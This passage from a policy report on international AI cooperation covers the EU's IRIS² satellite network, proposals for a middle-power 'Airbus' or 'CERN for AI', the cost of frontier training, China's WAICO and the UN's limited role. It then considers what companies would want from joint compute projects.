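The EU is also building a communications network, IRIS², for governments, armed forces and emergency services. ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) describes 348 satellites, 330 of them in low orbits and 18 in medium ones. The first launches are due by 2029. Authorised users in EU countries, Norway and Iceland will be able to communicate without depending on Starlink or another foreign operator.

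Under the 2023 EU regulation that created the programme, the Union owns the infrastructure built for governments, while companies pay for the commercial part. SpaceRISE, a group of three satellite companies (SES of Luxembourg, Eutelsat of France and Hispasat of Spain), will design, build and operate the system under a 12-year contract signed in December 2024. Eutelsat began in 1977 as an intergovernmental organisation like Intelsat.

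The companies are investing because they can sell capacity that governments don't use. Advanced Television's *EU Commission signs IRIS2 contracts* (2026) reports that Hispasat will invest up to €600 million in return for commercial rights. Hispasat also leads the work on antennas, control systems and ground connections, which has a budget of more than €1.6 billion.

The cost has grown from about €10.6 billion in the 2024 contract to more than €15.6 billion, according to Advanced Television. Part of the increase pays for 66 extra satellites, which the Commission added to provide more capacity for defence and emergencies. Several states are paying extra for their own needs. Poland has committed €656 million and Hungary €500 million, and Spain has announced between €1.6 billion and €2 billion.

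IRIS² is further along than the gigafactories. In September 2026 Eutelsat awarded contracts for all 330 low-orbit satellites, according to *Aerospacelab, Thales Alenia Space Secure €5.4 Billion in IRIS2 Contracts* (Parsonson, 2026). European companies can build these satellites and Europe has its own rockets, so the EU needs much less from American suppliers than it does for AI chips. Its members also agree on what the network is for. They still have to decide whether a gigafactory should provide cheap computing for start-ups, a European frontier model or protection against an American cut-off, since one site can't do all three at once.

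The network could carry a European crisis channel for AI warnings, though it would be of little use for training a model across several countries.

### Four plans for middle powers

Middle powers have more plans for a joint AI project than anyone else. Four of these plans are fairly well known, though they use different words for similar ideas.

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is aimed at "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and receive rights to the resulting models in proportion to their contributions. Ministers would supervise the project, but its managers could spend money and change direction without waiting for every government to agree.

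Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises a proposal by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for a laboratory that governments and companies would set up together. Airbus began in the 1960s, when no single European company could compete with Boeing, and it is now the world's largest aircraft maker.

Several plans are called "CERN for AI". In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the name to describe the gigafactories. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses it for a large research centre, which it has estimated would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, about as much as all seven gigafactories.

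In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose a smaller starting point. A few middle powers and public-interest organisations would build jointly owned compute, data sets, models and applications, beginning with pilot projects. Taylor and Tan cite a small cross-border prototype as evidence that this is feasible.

| Proposal | Members | Product | First steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford blueprint | Bridge powers, with looser research partners | Frontier models that members can license and adapt | Pool existing and planned computers, and rent more if necessary |
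| Airbus for AI | Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and others | A frontier laboratory with open infrastructure | Persuade governments and design the first stage with partners |
| CERN for AI | The EU and trusted partners | A research centre for trustworthy general-purpose AI | Fund the first three years |
| AI multilateralism | A small group of middle powers and public-interest organisations | Shared tools for particular public needs | Pilots in green energy trade, valuing nature and biosecurity, within a 36-month plan |

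### Could they build a frontier model?

Abecassis and colleagues claim that a partnership of bridge powers can produce frontier models. They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries splitting the cost of the 2028 training run would each pay $660 million, which all of them could afford.

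But a company at the frontier pays for much more than one training run. It also pays for experiments, failed attempts and the next generation of machines, and it may train several large models a year. The blueprint's projections are also lower than others it cites. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If costs kept growing at the blueprint's own rates, the leading cluster would cost about $74 billion in 2030, more than twice the cost of the whole gigafactory programme.

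The gap in annual spending is even wider. The €30 billion (about $34 billion) for the gigafactories is spread over several years, while Amazon planned to spend that much every two months in 2026. The roughly €2 billion of firmly committed public money equals about four days of Amazon's planned spending.

Governments chose these spending levels and could choose higher ones. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea have a combined GDP of more than $30 trillion. If they spent 0.5% of it each year, the total would be over $150 billion, which is close to Amazon's budget. For EU members, that 0.5% would be about half of what they pay for the entire EU budget, including farming and regional aid. No government has proposed spending on this scale.

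A more realistic case is a single large gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100. By the highest estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took about 650 million hours on H100 chips. The gigafactory could do the same amount of computing in about three and a half months if it did nothing else. If it opened in late 2028, the members could have their own model of this size in early 2029, about two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Better training methods would make the model stronger or cheaper by then, but OpenAI would have them too.

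The blueprint relied on a faster schedule, with five gigafactories opening by 2027. It also argued that how a project spends its money matters more than how much it has, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral as examples of companies that came close to the frontier while spending less. These examples are fair evidence that a well-run follower can stay close behind, but weaker evidence that governments could do so, since both are private companies that can hire people, drop projects and change plans quickly.

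Staff may be harder to get than chips. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the blueprint suggests that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. But that figure includes researchers who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California. It also relies on Google Scholar profiles, which favour people with long careers over the younger engineers who run large training jobs. Abecassis and colleagues concede that Meta, despite its money and computers, appears to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. A joint project would have to compete for the same people, probably with lower pay, though some might prefer to work for a public purpose.

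The partnership would have some advantages in data. Most training text is already public, but expert answers and corrections are expensive, and members could share the cost. Members' hospitals, courts and statistical offices also hold specialised data that no American company has.

An easier alternative is to adapt open-weight models. The blueprint estimates that these trail closed models by three months on some abilities and more than six months overall. A joint model that trailed by two years would be worse than the open-weight models its members could download for free. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences restrict some uses, such as military ones, and that American or Chinese security agencies may stop companies from releasing their best models. If that happened, a country that had only adapted other people's models would not be able to build the next one itself.

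The case for a middle-power project therefore depends on whether open releases continue. While they do, members would gain more from running and adapting open models on shared computers than from training their own frontier model. A small joint laboratory would still be useful in case the releases stop, because its staff would already have learned to train large models. The blueprint similarly argues that the investment would leave behind skilled people, data and infrastructure even if the project never reached the frontier.

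American suppliers could stop even a well-funded project because the blueprint assumes continued access to advanced chips, most of which American companies sell. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return, but withholding them would hurt every member waiting for chips.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up its own international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it there on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts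 ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States and the EU's members did not join.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined soon afterwards, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

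WAICO's powers are modest. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation covers only civilian AI. Its functions are to match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, train people, align technical standards and support open-source software. None of these would let it inspect a data centre or order a company to stop a training run.

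A council of all members will decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two thirds of those present and voting. At least two thirds of the members must attend. With 38 members, that means 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. The voting rules give China no special weight, whereas Intelsat's did give it to the United States. But China will still have plenty of influence as the host, the founder and probably the largest donor.

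WAICO needs few ratifications to start. If only three states had ratified, two of them could hold a valid meeting and decide for the whole organisation. Magliveras worries that WAICO would have an uncertain future if few other states ratified.

The council has to set members' annual contributions, which will be based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses and possibly adjusted for members' wealth. It can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, or earn income from joint projects, as long as this doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could pay for a training centre in Kenya, for example, if the council approved the gift.

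China itself could afford much more. Abecassis and colleagues expected its AI infrastructure spending to reach nearly $100 billion in 2025. China has many skilled engineers and far more electricity than it needs for AI, but it is short of advanced chips. Lending chips to other WAICO members would leave fewer for companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so for now it can more easily share open-weight models. Those models may increase Chinese influence more than the organisation's meetings do, since a ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model has a reason to follow Chinese standards.

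WAICO could become a shared infrastructure project if China's chip supply improved. Its functions are broad enough to cover joint data centres, and its members include many countries with very little compute. It is very unlikely to become a global regulator while the United States is not a member.

### What the UN could do

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to get governments to act on his call.

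The UN has two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in July 2026. Magliveras notes that neither can produce binding rules, and in August he saw no discussion of a UN treaty on AI. Governments could start negotiating one, but a year is very little time for almost 200 states to agree, and Trump rejected global regulation four days before Guterres spoke.

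A lack of money limits the UN even more. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.5 billion, which covers everything from political missions to human rights work, and members' late payments have left it short of cash. The UN can pay for scientific reports, meetings, training courses and small grants of computing time, but it cannot afford a frontier data centre, and the $3 billion fund that Guterres wants depends on donors.

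The UN is better placed to run the parts of shared infrastructure that need wide membership and little compute. It could, for instance, keep a register of national contacts for AI warnings or agree on a common form for reporting incidents. Countries that belong to neither an American coalition nor WAICO could use both.

### What companies would want

The largest American companies could build a global computing network without government money, and in effect they already have. A joint body would therefore need to offer them something they can't get alone.

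The simplest offer governments can make to a company is to be a guaranteed buyer. Under the gigafactory scheme, a company keeps its data centre and sells part of the computing time to governments in advance. The company has to do little beyond meeting the conditions in the contract, and it takes less risk in building ahead of demand. But the customer has to be reliable, and most of the public money depends on a budget that doesn't exist yet. A careful investor might prefer to build for a private customer that can sign now.

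Chip designers would gain from almost any version of shared infrastructure, since a government data centre needs the same hardware as a private one. They would object if the project required off-switches in their chips, or if a treaty limited how many chips other customers could buy.

Developers of frontier models have more to lose. They depend on trade secrets much more than on patents, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, so letting another country's engineers into a joint project could give away their main advantage. If the project also had a monopoly on large training runs, as MacAskill wants, they would have to stop competing. A company in the lead would probably fight this in Congress and in court, but one in fourth place might welcome it, because a share in the only frontier project could be worth more than a business that is falling behind.

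Smaller developers such as Mistral might support or oppose a joint project. If the project did the expensive initial training and licensed the resulting model, they could spend their money on adapting the model for banks or factories. The blueprint compares this to public roads, which let companies concentrate on their own business. If the project also sold finished products, it would be a subsidised competitor.

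Through a joint project, governments could offer companies not only money but also scarce grid connections, protection from foreign spies, and legal cover for safety agreements between rivals that might otherwise break competition law. These offers would matter more as training runs grew and attacks on laboratories became more serious. The American government is in the best position to make them, because it already has jurisdiction over the main companies and could combine the offers with a threat of export controls. Other governments have less power to threaten companies, so they will mostly have to pay them.
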